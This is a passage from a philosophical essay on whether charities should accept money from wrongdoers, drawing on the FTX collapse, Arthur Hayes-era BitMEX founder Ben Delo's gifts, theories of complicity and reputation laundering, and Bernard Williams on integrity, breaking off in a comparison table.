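The claim is most plausible when the money would otherwise do harm. Alexander George, who answered the same question as Pudner, recalls that the US Defense Department paid for much of the linguist Noam Chomsky's research in the 1960s and 1970s. Chomsky, a fierce critic of US foreign policy, maintained that every dollar he took was one dollar less for bombs. But George also says the military hoped the research would lead to machine translation, so if Chomsky had refused, the money might well have gone to another linguist.

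The claim was doubtful in Delo's case in 2020. He had joined Giving What We Can, whose members promise to support effective organisations, and an advisory group called Effective Giving UK was already helping him choose where to give. If one charity had turned him away, he could have given to a similar one. In general, the more a donor shares a charity's aims, the less good is lost when that charity refuses the money. This is a problem for effective altruists who use the argument, because several of the movement's largest donors have been effective altruists themselves. The claim is stronger if the whole movement refuses, because then even a committed donor may have nowhere good to give.

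Delo's later donations don't settle the matter. Geoghegan reports that he has given £44 million in 2026 to Reform UK, the British party led by Nigel Farage, a total that appears to include a £36 million pledge. This doesn't show that the movement lost the money by keeping its distance, because the donations came more than five years after the charges and a billionaire can fund both a party and a charity.

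It also matters who replaces the refused money. Open Philanthropy had already told a few grantees that Delo would pay for part of their grants. After the charges, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna covered the full amount, so those grantees lost nothing. The couple presumably had less left for other projects, though, so the good lost by refusing was whatever that money would have done elsewhere. If it would have gone to their least promising grant, less good was lost than if the original grantees had gone without Delo's share.

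The premise that refusing the money does not undo the wrong is true of a cigarette company, since refusing won't bring back the customers who died. It is much weaker for stolen money, because the food bank could send the $10,000 the bookkeeper stole to the employer instead of keeping it or returning it to the thief, and the premise is no reason to reject that option.

### Encouraging wrongdoers

Pudner's worry about encouragement is weak when applied to a single gift. Delo would probably not have checked his customers' identities if one charity had refused his cheque, given that prosecutors said BitMEX made substantial profits from its US customers.

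A policy of accepting such gifts could affect how people choose to earn money. In the forum thread, Wise worried about spreading a norm that it doesn't matter whether people earn money ethically as long as they donate it afterwards. This norm would probably not influence a tobacco executive, who has no reason to care what effective altruists think, but it could influence a student who is deciding how to earn to give and wants the movement's approval.

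The break-even calculation leaves out this effect because it covers only one gift at a time. Suppose charities accept 20 gifts like the one in the example, adding $16 million to good causes, and none of the gifts causes a scandal. If the pattern also leads one more young person to believe that fraud is acceptable, and the resulting collapse costs those causes $20 million, the policy has left them $4 million worse off, even though each gift looked worthwhile.

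Nobody in the thread had evidence of how often this happens, and it may be very rare. A gift that encourages some bad behaviour also isn't necessarily harmful overall. When critics argued that effective altruism undermines itself by supporting social structures that cause suffering, Chappell called this "terrible reasoning", because supporting an imperfect structure may still do the most good. The same applies to gifts from imperfect donors, so a charity should weigh any encouragement of bad behaviour against the lives the gift would save.

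### Whether anyone can estimate a scandal in advance

Nobody can estimate the chance of a scandal precisely enough to apply the 4% threshold. In early 2022, a charity considering an FTX grant could not have known whether that chance was 1% or 10%, and in the example those two figures lead to opposite decisions.

Estimates of harm can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In the same thread, the commenter Larks criticised an 80,000 Hours estimate that a job in finance did $42,000 of damage a year by making financial crises more likely. Larks pointed out that the figure in the source applied only to the riskiest 10% of those jobs, so the average was $4,200. An error that large in the estimated cost of a scandal would move the threshold from 4% to 40%, or to 0.4%.

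Effects on reputation are even harder to predict, because they depend on what other people will think. A commenter named Pablo recalled that the public reacted with hostility when Lawrence Lessig argued that universities that take money from criminals should take it only anonymously. Pablo had found the argument reasonable and would not have foreseen the reaction. He suspected that effective altruists underestimate such risks because they judge arguments on their merits and assume the public will too. Daniel added that the damage can come through partners rather than the press. A charity working on AI safety might need the goodwill of a laboratory such as DeepMind. Even people who don't object to the donor may think worse of the charity if they expect DeepMind to object.

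The cost is also hard to measure afterwards. GiveWell (2026) reports that it raised a record $616 million in the year to January 2026, 49% more than the year before. The FTX scandal clearly did not destroy fundraising for the charities that effective altruists most often recommend. But GiveWell's donors may never have connected it with FTX, and cuts to foreign aid in 2025 may have moved people to give more. A loss from the scandal equal to only 4% of what GiveWell raised that year would have been about $25 million, more than the whole cost in the example, and nobody could have detected it in the totals.

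Rough estimates are still enough for some cases. If a charity is confident that the chance of a scandal is below 1% and the cost below $50 million, it can accept the $1 million gift, because the threshold is then at least 1.6%. If the donor is under indictment, the chance is perhaps 20%, and the charity should refuse if a scandal would cost at least $10 million. Between these cases, the answer depends on numbers the charity has to guess, and it has an obvious motive to guess low.

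### A wrongdoer's chance to do good

O'Keefe also argued that, regardless of how many lives a gift would save, people should not be judged by the worst thing they have done. He thought even criminals should be allowed, and encouraged, to do good, whether as penance or out of a real wish to become better. He later added that refusing such donors fits badly with the less punitive approach to crime that Open Philanthropy supported. He also thought that Delo's alleged conduct was no worse than a lifetime of eating factory-farmed meat, which effective altruists tolerate in one another.

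This argument is partly right. If a woman who stole cars at 20 gives $50 a month to a malaria charity at 40, sending the money back would be cruel. Barring charities from ever accepting gifts from anyone with a conviction would punish people for life and lead to deaths that their gifts could have prevented.

The argument shows that wrongdoers should be able to give, but it doesn't show that a particular charity has to accept their money. A donor refused by one organisation can usually give to another, or hand cash directly to poor people. The argument also doesn't cover a thief who donates his victims' savings, because he gives up nothing of his own.

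Penance also requires some admission of wrong. Delo pleaded guilty, but he has since called his conviction a "blip" and a "non-crime", according to *Reform's £4m donor "thumbed his nose at the law", US prosecutors said* (Geoghegan, 2026). He may be right that the law was bad. Linch, another commenter in the thread, warned against confusing legality with morality and was not convinced that Delo had acted particularly immorally. If Delo did little wrong, he has little to atone for, and the better defence of his gifts is that they were never very questionable. If the offence was serious, his remarks make it hard to see the gifts as penance.

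Barsky suggests that a charity ask whether the donor has taken responsibility and changed their practices, and discuss its concerns with them before deciding. A company that runs abusive detention centres might agree to reform them, and the charity would then have done some good beyond spending the money. If the company refused but still wanted its name on the building, the charity would have good reason to think the company mainly wanted publicity.

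### What high stakes can justify

Hauke Hillebrandt replied to O'Keefe within hours. He thought justifying potentially bad things by the stakes of effective altruist work "feels like a slippery slope and a bit fanatic", and wanted principled reasons that would hold for all charities. He objected less to the part of the comment that weighed particular costs and benefits.

Theft illustrates his worry. If $5,500 saves a child and a wealthy depositor would barely miss it, then stealing $5,500 from the depositor to buy bednets also seems to do far more good than harm. The thief could claim that the depositor would have spent the money on something worse. Most effective altruists would reject this argument for theft, and a reason that equally supports theft can't be enough to show that accepting a gift is permissible.

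O'Keefe did not defend theft, but parts of his comment moved in that direction. He argued that legal risk was not categorically different from other risks, and that the movement should not reject donors' gifts because they took such risks for the greater good. He also said it should not shun "would-be Robin Hoods", though Robin Hood was a thief. But his comment doesn't prove that accepting gifts from lawbreakers leads people to break the law themselves, and a charity can take Delo's money while condemning what he did.

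A defender of the argument can answer that theft violates a moral constraint, while accepting a gift does not. This answer is reasonable, but it adds a premise to the original argument, and no estimate of the number of lives saved can establish that premise. Someone could agree that the gift would save 145 people, that the donor would otherwise waste the money and that no scandal will follow, and still think that the charity would wrong the depositors by taking it.

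## Whether accepting a gift makes the recipient complicit

A charity could wrong the depositors by becoming a party to the theft. In ordinary speech, people use "complicit" for almost any unsavoury connection, from driving a robber's getaway car to sitting at his table at a wedding. In that loose sense, every disputed gift makes the recipient complicit, so the accusation means very little.

### Three conditions for complicity

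Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, offer a stricter definition. Complicity, as they put it in a later summary of the book (2017), is a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong, of a kind that does or could help to cause it. They set three minimum conditions:

1. A person contributes to what the wrongdoer does, and not by accident or under compulsion.
2. The person knows that they are contributing, or is to blame for not knowing.
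3. The person knows that what the wrongdoer does is wrong, or is to blame for not knowing.

A person can be complicit in a wrong without wanting it to happen. Some philosophers, such as Christopher Kutz, define complicity by an intention to take part, but Lepora and Goodin think this definition is too strict. If you hand Sam a match knowing that he will use it to kill someone, you are complicit in the killing even if you intended only to hand over a match. Sharing Sam's purpose would make your complicity worse. So a charity that despises its donor can still be complicit in what the donor does.

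Someone who meets the conditions has "a case to answer", and may have a good answer. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong is always wrong in itself but can still be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Gregory Mellema, in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016), agrees that an accomplice must contribute something but argues that contributing is always blameworthy.

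This disagreement matters for effective altruists, who will often want to defend accepting a gift by pointing to the lives it saved. Suppose an aid worker pays a militia's toll to get medicine through a roadblock. The worker has helped to fund the militia, but if there was no other road, it seems harsh to blame the worker. Lepora and Goodin's view fits this case better. It also explains why the worker should keep looking for another road, since funding the militia is still bad even when paying the toll is right.

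Complicity also comes in degrees. According to Lepora and Goodin, the degree depends among other things on how close the contribution was to the wrong, whether it could be reversed and how often the person made it.

### What a charity does when it banks a cheque

Suppose the bookkeeper from the earlier example steals $10,000 in March and gives it to the food bank in April. The food bank benefits from the theft, but it can't have contributed to it, because the theft was already over. Benefiting is not enough to make the food bank complicit, just as a locksmith who sells more locks after a burglary is not complicit in the burglary.

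It would be different if the food bank's director had told the bookkeeper in February that the charity never asks where money comes from. That would have been encouragement, and it would have contributed to the theft if it helped the bookkeeper decide. Lepora and Goodin count contributions that *could* have made a difference, so the director may be complicit even if the bookkeeper would have stolen the money anyway.

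Condoning a wrong means treating it afterwards as though it were acceptable. For example, the director might learn of the theft in May and still seat the bookkeeper at the top table at the dinner. A chart in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists condoning twice, once among things that contribute nothing and once among forms of complicity. Which one applies depends on whether the condoning contributes to a later wrong. If the bookkeeper has retired, the dinner insults the employer but causes no further theft. If the bookkeeper still keeps the firm's accounts and takes the invitation as a sign that nobody minds, the director has contributed to the next theft.

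A charity that accepts money from a wrong always benefits from it, but rarely contributes to it if the wrong is finished. Complicity is harder to judge when the wrong is still going on, as when stolen money is kept from its owner. If the food bank knows about the theft and spends the $10,000 anyway, it makes the money harder to recover, so it is complicit in the employer's continuing loss, though not in the original theft. With a cigarette company, the continuing wrong (if it is one) is the sale of cigarettes. A children's hospital that accepts the company's money quietly doesn't add to those sales, but it might if it puts the company's name on the building.

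FTX's fraud was still going on when the Future Fund made its grants in 2022. A researcher who received a grant that spring, had no reason to suspect anything and never spoke about the donor in public may have benefited from the fraud, but was not complicit in it.

### How reputation laundering works

Reputation laundering, a wrongdoer's use of gifts to gain respectability that hides or excuses the wrong, is the main way a charity could contribute after the money has been made. It takes four steps:

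1. The wrongdoer gives money to a respected cause.
2. The public hears of the gift and connects the giver with the cause.
3. People trust the giver more, including in matters that have nothing to do with charity.
4. The giver uses that trust to continue the wrong or to keep people from looking into it.

The process can fail at any step. A gift that stays secret never reaches the second step, and a notorious donor may not get past the third. For some donors, the process stops once they are admired. Lawrence Lessig, quoted in Quartz, observes that people who know little about Rockefeller or Carnegie think nothing bad of them, "because whitewashing works". That may be unfair to the people those men harmed, but both men are dead and can't use their reputations in business.

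The Sackler family is a more worrying example. Its company, Purdue Pharma, made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, and its marketing of the drug contributed to the opioid crisis. In Michigan Public's *Philanthropy in science has little oversight. Jeffrey Epstein exploited that* (2026), Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar of philanthropy, cites the family's large gifts to universities and scientific institutions as a case of rich people cultivating their reputations. The gifts plausibly made the family's name respectable, but the charge that recipients were complicit in the company's opioid sales requires that the gifts helped it sell more pills, which is much harder to show.

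O'Keefe answered the worry about whitewashing by arguing that good acts belong in any fair judgement of a person. This argument has some merit. If a crooked banker pays for 1,000 bednets, the children under them are protected, and the banker deserves some credit for that.

People who credit a donor with generosity also take it as evidence of honesty, and the donor decides how much of this evidence they see. A customer who hears that a banker bought bednets may conclude that the banker can be trusted with deposits, which doesn't follow. The banker also deserves much less credit for the nets if depositors' money paid for them.

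William MacAskill, who was Bankman-Fried's first in-person contact with the movement, now thinks he made this kind of mistake. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), a podcast interview, he says he was perhaps "swept up" in assuming that people who give a lot and don't eat animals would also have integrity. He now assumes that effective altruists are about average in other moral traits unless there is good evidence otherwise. He had met Bankman-Fried one-to-one perhaps half a dozen times, and a customer who had only read a magazine profile had even less basis for judging whether Bankman-Fried was honest as well as generous.

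Gifts may also affect the giver. MacAskill worries about "moral licensing", the idea that doing one good thing makes people feel entitled to do something bad, though he says he doesn't know how well the experiments behind it replicate. If the effect is real, a charity's gratitude could encourage a fraudster even if the public never hears of it.

Even a small reputation-laundering effect could outweigh the good done by the gifts. If the reputation Bankman-Fried gained from giving brought in just 1.75% of the $8 billion that customers lost, that share equals what the FTX Foundation gave away. Nobody knows the true percentage. But a dollar spent on bednets may do more good than a dollar lost by a cryptocurrency trader does harm, and some of these customers might have lost their money on another exchange anyway.

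### MacAskill and Bankman-Fried's career

Effective altruists can't say they had no influence on how Bankman-Fried made his money, as most charities could say of a donor who sent an unexpected cheque. In *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny*, Nitasha Tiku (2022) reported that the movement had for more than a decade encouraged students at elite universities to take high-paying jobs in finance.

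MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that he and Bankman-Fried met for lunch in 2012, before MacAskill's talk about careers in Boston. Bankman-Fried had been active on an online utilitarian ethics forum and was already considering earning to give, along with politics and journalism. About six months later, at a vegan conference, he told MacAskill that he had an internship at the trading firm Jane Street. MacAskill was impressed that he had acted on the ideas, because most people who found them compelling did not.

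In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar gives MacAskill a larger part in the story, as the man who persuaded Bankman-Fried to go into finance instead of animal welfare. MacAskill measures what people achieve by the difference between what happens because of them and what would have happened anyway, which is how a donor comes to have "saved a life". Wenar replies that if people get credit for everything good that wouldn't have happened without them, they must also answer for everything bad. By that reasoning, he argues, MacAskill should be asking to go to prison alongside Bankman-Fried.

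As an argument about blame, this fails. A driving instructor whose pupil robs a bank ten years later and escapes by car may have made a difference to the robbery, but is not to blame for it. The instructor does not meet Lepora and Goodin's second and third conditions, having neither known nor had reason to know what the lessons were for. Similarly, MacAskill recommended a lawful career to a student who seemed thoughtful and committed. It is also unclear how much difference he made, because a mathematically gifted physics student might well have gone into finance anyway.

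Wenar's argument is stronger as a criticism of how the movement counts its successes. If effective altruists cite one billionaire's donations as evidence for earning to give, they have to count the same billionaire's fraud as evidence against it. Most people who earn to give defraud nobody, but one case on the scale of FTX could outweigh the good done by many honest donors. This is a reason to change the advice to earn to give, for instance by warning students more bluntly about crime, but it doesn't make the advisers accomplices.

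### How far the movement's goodwill helped FTX

Effective altruists also helped Bankman-Fried's businesses directly. When he founded Alameda in 2017, he recruited young traders from the movement and pitched the firm to like-minded investors as a way to make a lot of money and do a lot of good, according to Prospect. Nishad Singh, later FTX's head of engineering and one of the executives who pleaded guilty, told the venture capital firm Sequoia that all of Alameda's initial employees and funding came from effective altruists. Helping to start a trading firm is not the same as contributing to a fraud, but FTX might not have existed without them.

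The goodwill mattered again in September 2022, when Sequoia, an investor in FTX, published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried. The writer called ethical behaviour FTX's competitive advantage, described Bankman-Fried as a utilitarian inspired by Peter Singer and said he would trust him with his own money. The profile, which appeared two months before customers found that they couldn't withdraw their deposits, is an example of the third step of laundering.

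MacAskill says that the "biggest thing" he did to tie Bankman-Fried's name to effective altruism was to advise the Future Fund and appear on its website. He also talked about Bankman-Fried on podcasts as a successful example of earning to give who planned to give away 99% of his wealth. He denies that anyone coordinated an effort to make Bankman-Fried a spokesperson. The publicity worried him at first, because neither cryptocurrency nor billionaires had a good reputation, but the coverage was so positive that the worry faded.

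Bankman-Fried wanted everything to carry the name FTX Foundation. MacAskill pushed for a separate name, which became the Future Fund, because he thought no charity should be tied so closely to a company, especially a cryptocurrency company. He had no suspicions about Bankman-Fried himself.

The clearest case of lending trust happened in private. In text messages that became public during the litigation over Twitter, MacAskill offered to put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk, who was about to buy the company. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!" *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) explains that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment that would give him more to donate, and that MacAskill only wanted to let the two men talk. The partnership never happened, so the endorsement probably did little harm. But a charity that only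 accepts donations never has to vouch for the donor in this way.

Other things made Bankman-Fried look trustworthy too. Leading investment firms had backed FTX, and he was a large political donor. Musk's banker at Morgan Stanley twice mentioned his major donations to the Democrats when recommending him. The movement's goodwill was therefore one cause among several, and nobody has measured how much of the trust in FTX came from it.

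Whether any of this was complicity depends on what the people involved knew. MacAskill and the Future Fund's staff certainly improved Bankman-Fried's reputation, and they almost certainly knew it. There is no good evidence that they knew about the fraud, but they may have been to blame for not knowing. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that people had been telling the movement's leaders since 2018 that he was unethical, duplicitous and negligent in running Alameda. MacAskill remembers hearing that he was reckless and a poor manager, and says that FTX's later success seemed to prove the critics wrong.

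If TIME's sources are right, effective altruism's leaders had reason to doubt Sam Bankman-Fried's honesty, though the first warnings came before FTX existed, so they can't have been about its customers' deposits. The leaders could be at fault for trusting him despite his record without being at fault for missing the theft of those deposits. On this evidence, they seem careless but not complicit in the theft.

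The movement was careless mostly in vouching for Bankman-Fried. In an interview for Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg told MacAskill about a criticism he had heard, that presenting someone as a spokesperson calls for more checks than accepting their money. This seems right, because an endorsement puts people outside the charity at risk. Some leaders did see a danger, but apparently it was that Bankman-Fried's name might damage the movement's. A commenter on MacAskill's post quotes a message that The New Yorker found in the leaders' Slack channel while reporting on the movement's complicity. The writer warned that Bankman-Fried's reputation was "very bad" in some circles and closely tied to effective altruism, and called this "a major PR vulnerability". In the passage quoted, the writer doesn't ask whether the movement's name was helping him.

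### Reich's view that repair comes first

Reich told Quartz that when the money itself is tainted, the donor owes reparations, and charities should refuse the money unless their work addresses the harm the donor did. He thinks the Sacklers who were involved should be allowed to give only to organisations fighting opioid addiction.

Reich's rule would direct an opioid fortune to addiction treatment. That is plausible, but effective altruists will notice that the money could save more lives elsewhere. Suppose the fortune's owner has $55 million to give, and saving a life costs $55,000 through addiction treatment but $5,500 through malaria programs. The money could save 1,000 people from addiction or 10,000 children from malaria, so following Reich's rule would mean 9,000 more deaths.

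Reich could answer that the owner isn't free to choose. Someone who owes a neighbour $5,500 can't settle the debt by sending the money to a malaria charity, even though the children it helps need the money more. If the owner made the fortune by misleading doctors about the risk of addiction, the patients have a similar claim to the money. Many of them are dead or impossible to trace, so treating other people with addictions is the nearest substitute. But those people may never have taken the company's pills, and once the money can't reach the victims, the case for preferring strangers in the same country to children with malaria is weaker.

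The rule works differently for a fraud with known victims. Suppose a broker steals $20,000 from each of 400 savers, then offers $1 million to a charity that counsels fraud victims. Reich's rule, read literally, would let the charity accept, because its work addresses the harm. But that money would repay 50 of the savers in full, and they would surely rather have their savings than counselling. If the rule is meant to repair the harm, the charity should tell the broker to pay the savers first. Aquinas's rule for stolen goods leads to the same conclusion.

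Reich doesn't say when the donor has done enough. If the broker repays all 400 savers with interest, serves a sentence and then offers a gift from honest earnings, nothing seems left to repair. Reich seems to allow for this. He told Michigan Public that no money is untainted, and that a gift from someone who had served time might be a kind of atonement if the university discussed it openly.

Using a gift to repair the harm its donor caused doesn't prevent reputation laundering either. An opioid company's owner might gain more respect from a new addiction clinic than from a museum wing, because the clinic makes the owner look sorry. Reich separately proposes an intermediary organisation that would take money from "dastardly" people and choose which charities receive it, which would limit the donors' influence and allow some system of reparations. It would also help limit laundering, because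 donors could still boast about their gifts to the intermediary but not about a friendship with the charity.

### The charge of "moral laundering"

In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, an opinion piece published in Fortune on 5 December 2026, Elizabeth Scharpf (2026) argues that technology investors took an idea from development economics, claimed it as their own and used it to excuse reckless ways of getting rich. Scharpf is an economist who founded a company that makes affordable menstrual pads in Rwanda. Her two examples are Bankman-Fried and the AI company Anthropic, which went public on 19 November. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, while its filing for investors has more than 90 pages on risks, some of them "catastrophic or existential".

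Effective altruists did rely on the trials that Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee pioneered, and perhaps they should say so more often. But using other people's evidence doesn't conceal wrongdoing, so the complaint about borrowed ideas can be true without supporting the rest of the criticism.

The best reply to the main charge is that laundering requires a wrong and someone who overlooks it because of the gifts. Bankman-Fried's case has both. For Anthropic, Scharpf has to show that building a technology with such risks is wrong, which many people believe and many others dispute, and that the pledge makes regulators or the public more lenient. The piece gives no evidence that it does. Anthropic also hasn't kept the risks secret, though this counts for less than it seems, because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list everything that might go wrong.

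Scharpf is still right that "promising to give away billions doesn't excuse reckless greed today". Effective altruists have to agree if they mean it when they say that the ends don't justify the means. Pledges deserve more suspicion than gifts, because a donor can enjoy the credit for years before paying. People were already praising Bankman-Fried for the 99% he planned to give when his foundation had given only a small part of his apparent fortune. If a business would look reckless with founders who intended to keep every dollar, a pledge to give the money away is no reason to think better of it.

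## Whether integrity forbids taking the proceeds of wrongdoing

People at a charity that had no part in a fraud, and did nothing to make the fraudster look respectable, may still feel that the charity shouldn't be funded by the money. People often explain this feeling by saying that someone with integrity would refuse it. The four-step argument about hypocrisy relies on the same thought in its second premise, that accepting questionable money violates honesty and integrity. But people use "integrity" to mean at least three different things.

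### Three meanings of integrity

In one sense, people have integrity if they obey moral constraints even when breaking them looks beneficial. For example, an accountant with integrity would refuse her boss's offer of a $55,000 bonus for hiding a loss, even though she could use the money to save ten children. The Centre for Effective Altruism seems to have had this sense in mind when it wrote about honesty and rules of good conduct. Integrity in this sense forbids accepting a gift only if there is a moral constraint against accepting it. Nearly everyone recognises constraints against lying and stealing, but a constraint against accepting money from liars and thieves is less familiar and needs an argument.

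Integrity can also mean living by the values one professes. An anti-smoking charity that takes a cigarette company's money fails by this standard, while a malaria charity that has never said anything about tobacco does not. But a charity can meet the standard by professing less. If its published policy is to take money from anybody, no donation violates that policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* raises a similar problem for theories that equate integrity with having a harmonious self. A used-car dealer who is wholeheartedly devoted to getting the highest price, and lies whenever that helps, has no inner conflict, but nobody would call him a person of integrity.

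The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's view that integrity means standing up for one's best judgement in front of other people. Selling out one's views for a reward is a failure of integrity in this sense, so a charity's integrity depends largely on how it acts after accepting the money. A director who used to criticise the tobacco industry has sold out if she goes quiet once a cigarette company becomes a donor, but not if she criticises the industry as loudly as before.

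The third meaning comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that people's deepest commitments make them who they are. On his view, someone with integrity acts from those commitments and doesn't treat them as one more item in a calculation. Williams used this idea to criticise utilitarianism, and one of his examples is a job offer that resembles a tainted gift.

### George and the charity director

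Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain of his wife's having to work is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

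Utilitarians will say that George should obviously take the job. Williams objected more to the "obviously" than to the conclusion. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. But he rejected a way of thinking in which it makes no difference whether George or someone else develops the weapons. He believed that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

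The movement's own career advice is fairly close to Williams's view. It warns against seriously harmful careers, which would mean that George should refuse the job, at least in most cases. Carmichael quotes another guideline, which is to leave a job if "there is a large gap between your daily conduct and your core commitment". But this advice is about how people earn money, and a charity receiving a gift is in a different position.

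Suppose Ruth runs a malaria charity. Her mother died of lung cancer, and she campaigned against the tobacco industry for 20 years before she took the job. A cigarette company offers the charity $1.1 million and wants no publicity. Spent on bednets, the money would save 200 children. If Ruth refuses, the company will give the money to a badly run charity that will save 20. So 180 more children will die if she refuses, and her disgust at the company seems minor by comparison.

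A utilitarian might call Ruth squeamish, a reply Williams took seriously. If accepting is best leaving her feelings aside, then a utilitarian would see those feelings as irrational, and arguably they should count for nothing. Yet utilitarians have traditionally counted all unhappiness, whatever its cause, and Williams pointed out that this could favour expelling a harmless minority because a prejudiced majority dislikes it. The same problem arises with the public's disgust at tainted money.

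Williams helps explain why Ruth might refuse, but she has less reason to refuse than George does. George would be doing what he opposes, whereas Ruth would be buying bednets, and the company would make its cigarettes with or without her. If each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, that favours accepting the money. Ruth's situation would be closer to George's if she were offered pay to promote cigarettes.

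Ruth is also deciding for a charity that exists to prevent malaria, and its supporters never agreed to join her campaign against tobacco. Her conviction might be a good reason to resign or to leave the decision to the board, but it is a poor reason for the charity to let 180 children die. An anti-smoking charity would have better grounds to refuse the money, because opposing tobacco is its purpose.

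Integrity in Williams's sense also requires different things of different people. Ruth's successor, who never campaigned against anything, could accept the same cheque with a clear conscience. An effective altruist whose deepest commitment is to help as many people as possible might betray that commitment by refusing. This is a version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most influential reply to Williams, which is that a utilitarian George wouldn't be acting against his convictions by taking the job. So Williams's idea can't establish that everyone should refuse a gift, though it can explain why a particular person can't bring themselves to accept it.

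### What effective altruists wrote in 2022

Effective altruists were already discussing moral constraints before FTX collapsed. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, published on 2 September 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, but they can't reliably define or measure it, and they disagree about what it is.

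Karnofsky imagined that 80% of the movement's utilitarians thought their theory supported honesty and 20% thought it didn't. He expected such a community to be "full of deception". The dishonest fifth might then change the calculation for the rest, making the problem worse, because honesty works better where it is common. He believed the real movement mostly avoided this because its members were reasonable people with mixed values, who wrote more like maximisers than they acted. David Manheim (2022), in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, replied that effective altruism doesn't require maximising, and that a maximising outlook was already doing substantial damage.

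As FTX failed in November, Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that fraud could not be justified even if it raised huge amounts for good causes. He described his version of effective altruism as "being a good citizen, while ambitiously working toward a better world". MacAskill wrote that a clear-thinking effective altruist "should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning", and that people who think they are the exception are fooling themselves. He linked to earlier statements of this principle, including an essay by Karnofsky and passages from his own book *What We Owe the Future*.

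In *We must be very clear*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) called himself "about as hardcore of a total utilitarian as it is possible to be", so he couldn't appeal to a constraint that holds whatever the consequences. He still concluded that fraud in the service of effective altruism is "basically unacceptable", and he thought that people who had unknowingly benefited from such a fraud were obliged to condemn it.

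Peter Singer was less willing to reject the idea that the end justifies the means. In Common Dreams' *Has the FTX Debacle Discredited Effective Altruism?* (2022), he argued that it sometimes does, as when people lied to the Gestapo to protect the Jews they were hiding. He also defended Booker T. Washington, the Black educator who founded the Tuskegee Institute. Washington let wealthy white donors believe that the institute taught only trades, farming and domestic service, because they would not have paid for Black students to study philosophy or politics. But Singer thought Bankman-Fried's alleged deception was unjustified, because it was unnecessary and dishonesty is inherently risky.

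Singer is surely right about the Gestapo, and anyone who rejects "ends justify the means" without exception has to explain what people should have said at the door. But his exception is dangerous for effective altruists. Most people rarely have to choose between telling the truth and saving a life, but someone who believes that $5,500 saves a child can see that choice in every fundraising letter. If saving a life is enough to justify a lie, the exception will soon apply so often that the rule means little. Effective altruists therefore need a narrower exception, perhaps limited to emergencies in which the person being deceived is trying to do something terrible. That would allow deceiving the Gestapo but probably not Washington's donors.

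### From committing fraud to taking the proceeds

Karnofsky, MacAskill and Hubinger were all writing about whether to commit fraud, and none of them said in those statements that a charity must refuse money from someone who had committed it. Less than two hours after Hubinger posted, a commenter called Jason pointed out that condemning fraud was "a rather low bar", and that the harder question was whether people who had received the money had to return it.

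One might try to get from one to the other like this:

1. Nobody should commit fraud, even for a good cause.
2. This donor committed fraud.
3. Therefore a charity should not take this donor's money.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise restricts what the donor may do and the conclusion is about what the charity may do. Similarly, a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others, but if a stranger murders someone and the victim's family offers the organs, the surgeon may use them. A person can refuse to do wrong for a good end and still do good with what someone else's wrongdoing has left behind.

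The argument needs another premise. One candidate is that people have a duty not to profit from wrongs, but this is too broad, because trauma surgeons and locksmiths profit from other people's crimes. A more plausible version is that nobody should knowingly keep the *proceeds* of a wrong. The contract killer's box of cash counts against this version, since burning money that nobody can claim would help no one. A third version is that nobody should keep the proceeds while a victim still has a claim to them.

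The third version is hard to deny, and it would cover stolen deposits. Paul Christiano relied on something like it in a comment on Hubinger's post, where he explained why his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, planned to return a $1.25 million FTX grant. He wrote that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. But this premise is about who owns the money and has little to do with the recipient's integrity. It gives Ruth no reason to refuse the cigarette company unless the company's customers have a claim to its profits.

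Another possible reason to refuse the proceeds is a policy of denying wrongdoers what they wanted. Suppose the murderer in the transplant case killed *so that* the five patients would live, and left a note saying so. If the surgeon uses the organs, the plan succeeds, and the next person with the same idea can expect it to succeed again. Many people who would accept the organs in the original case would hesitate here. Similarly, if a fraudster steals in order to give, a charity that spends the money completes the fraudster's plan.

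This premise applies to fewer donors than it may seem to. A company that sells cigarettes for profit already has what it wanted, whether or not Ruth cashes the cheque. A donor who wants a good reputation gets nothing from a charity that takes the money silently. If Bankman-Fried's talk of ethics was mostly a front, spending his money on bednets didn't give him much of what he wanted. The policy works best against sincere altruists who are willing to steal. They are probably rare, but they are exactly the people an effective altruist organisation should worry about encouraging.

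Even then, refusing can discourage the next thief only if the thief can predict it, so the charity has to follow a policy.

### Single gifts and general policies

Judging each gift separately can avoid the wrong answers that a general rule will sometimes give. For example, a ban on donors with criminal convictions would turn away a reformed car thief who gives $50 a month. But people who judge case by case also make mistakes, and when their charity needs the money, they will tend to err towards accepting it.

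For example, a charity might receive 20 questionable offers of $1 million each over the years. Three of them would each lead to a scandal that costs $10 million, and the other 17 are harmless. Five of the 20 donors are under indictment, including two of the three who would cause a scandal. The table compares some ways of deciding which offers to accept.

| How the charity decides | Gifts accepted | Scandals | Net result |
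|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 3 | −$10 million |
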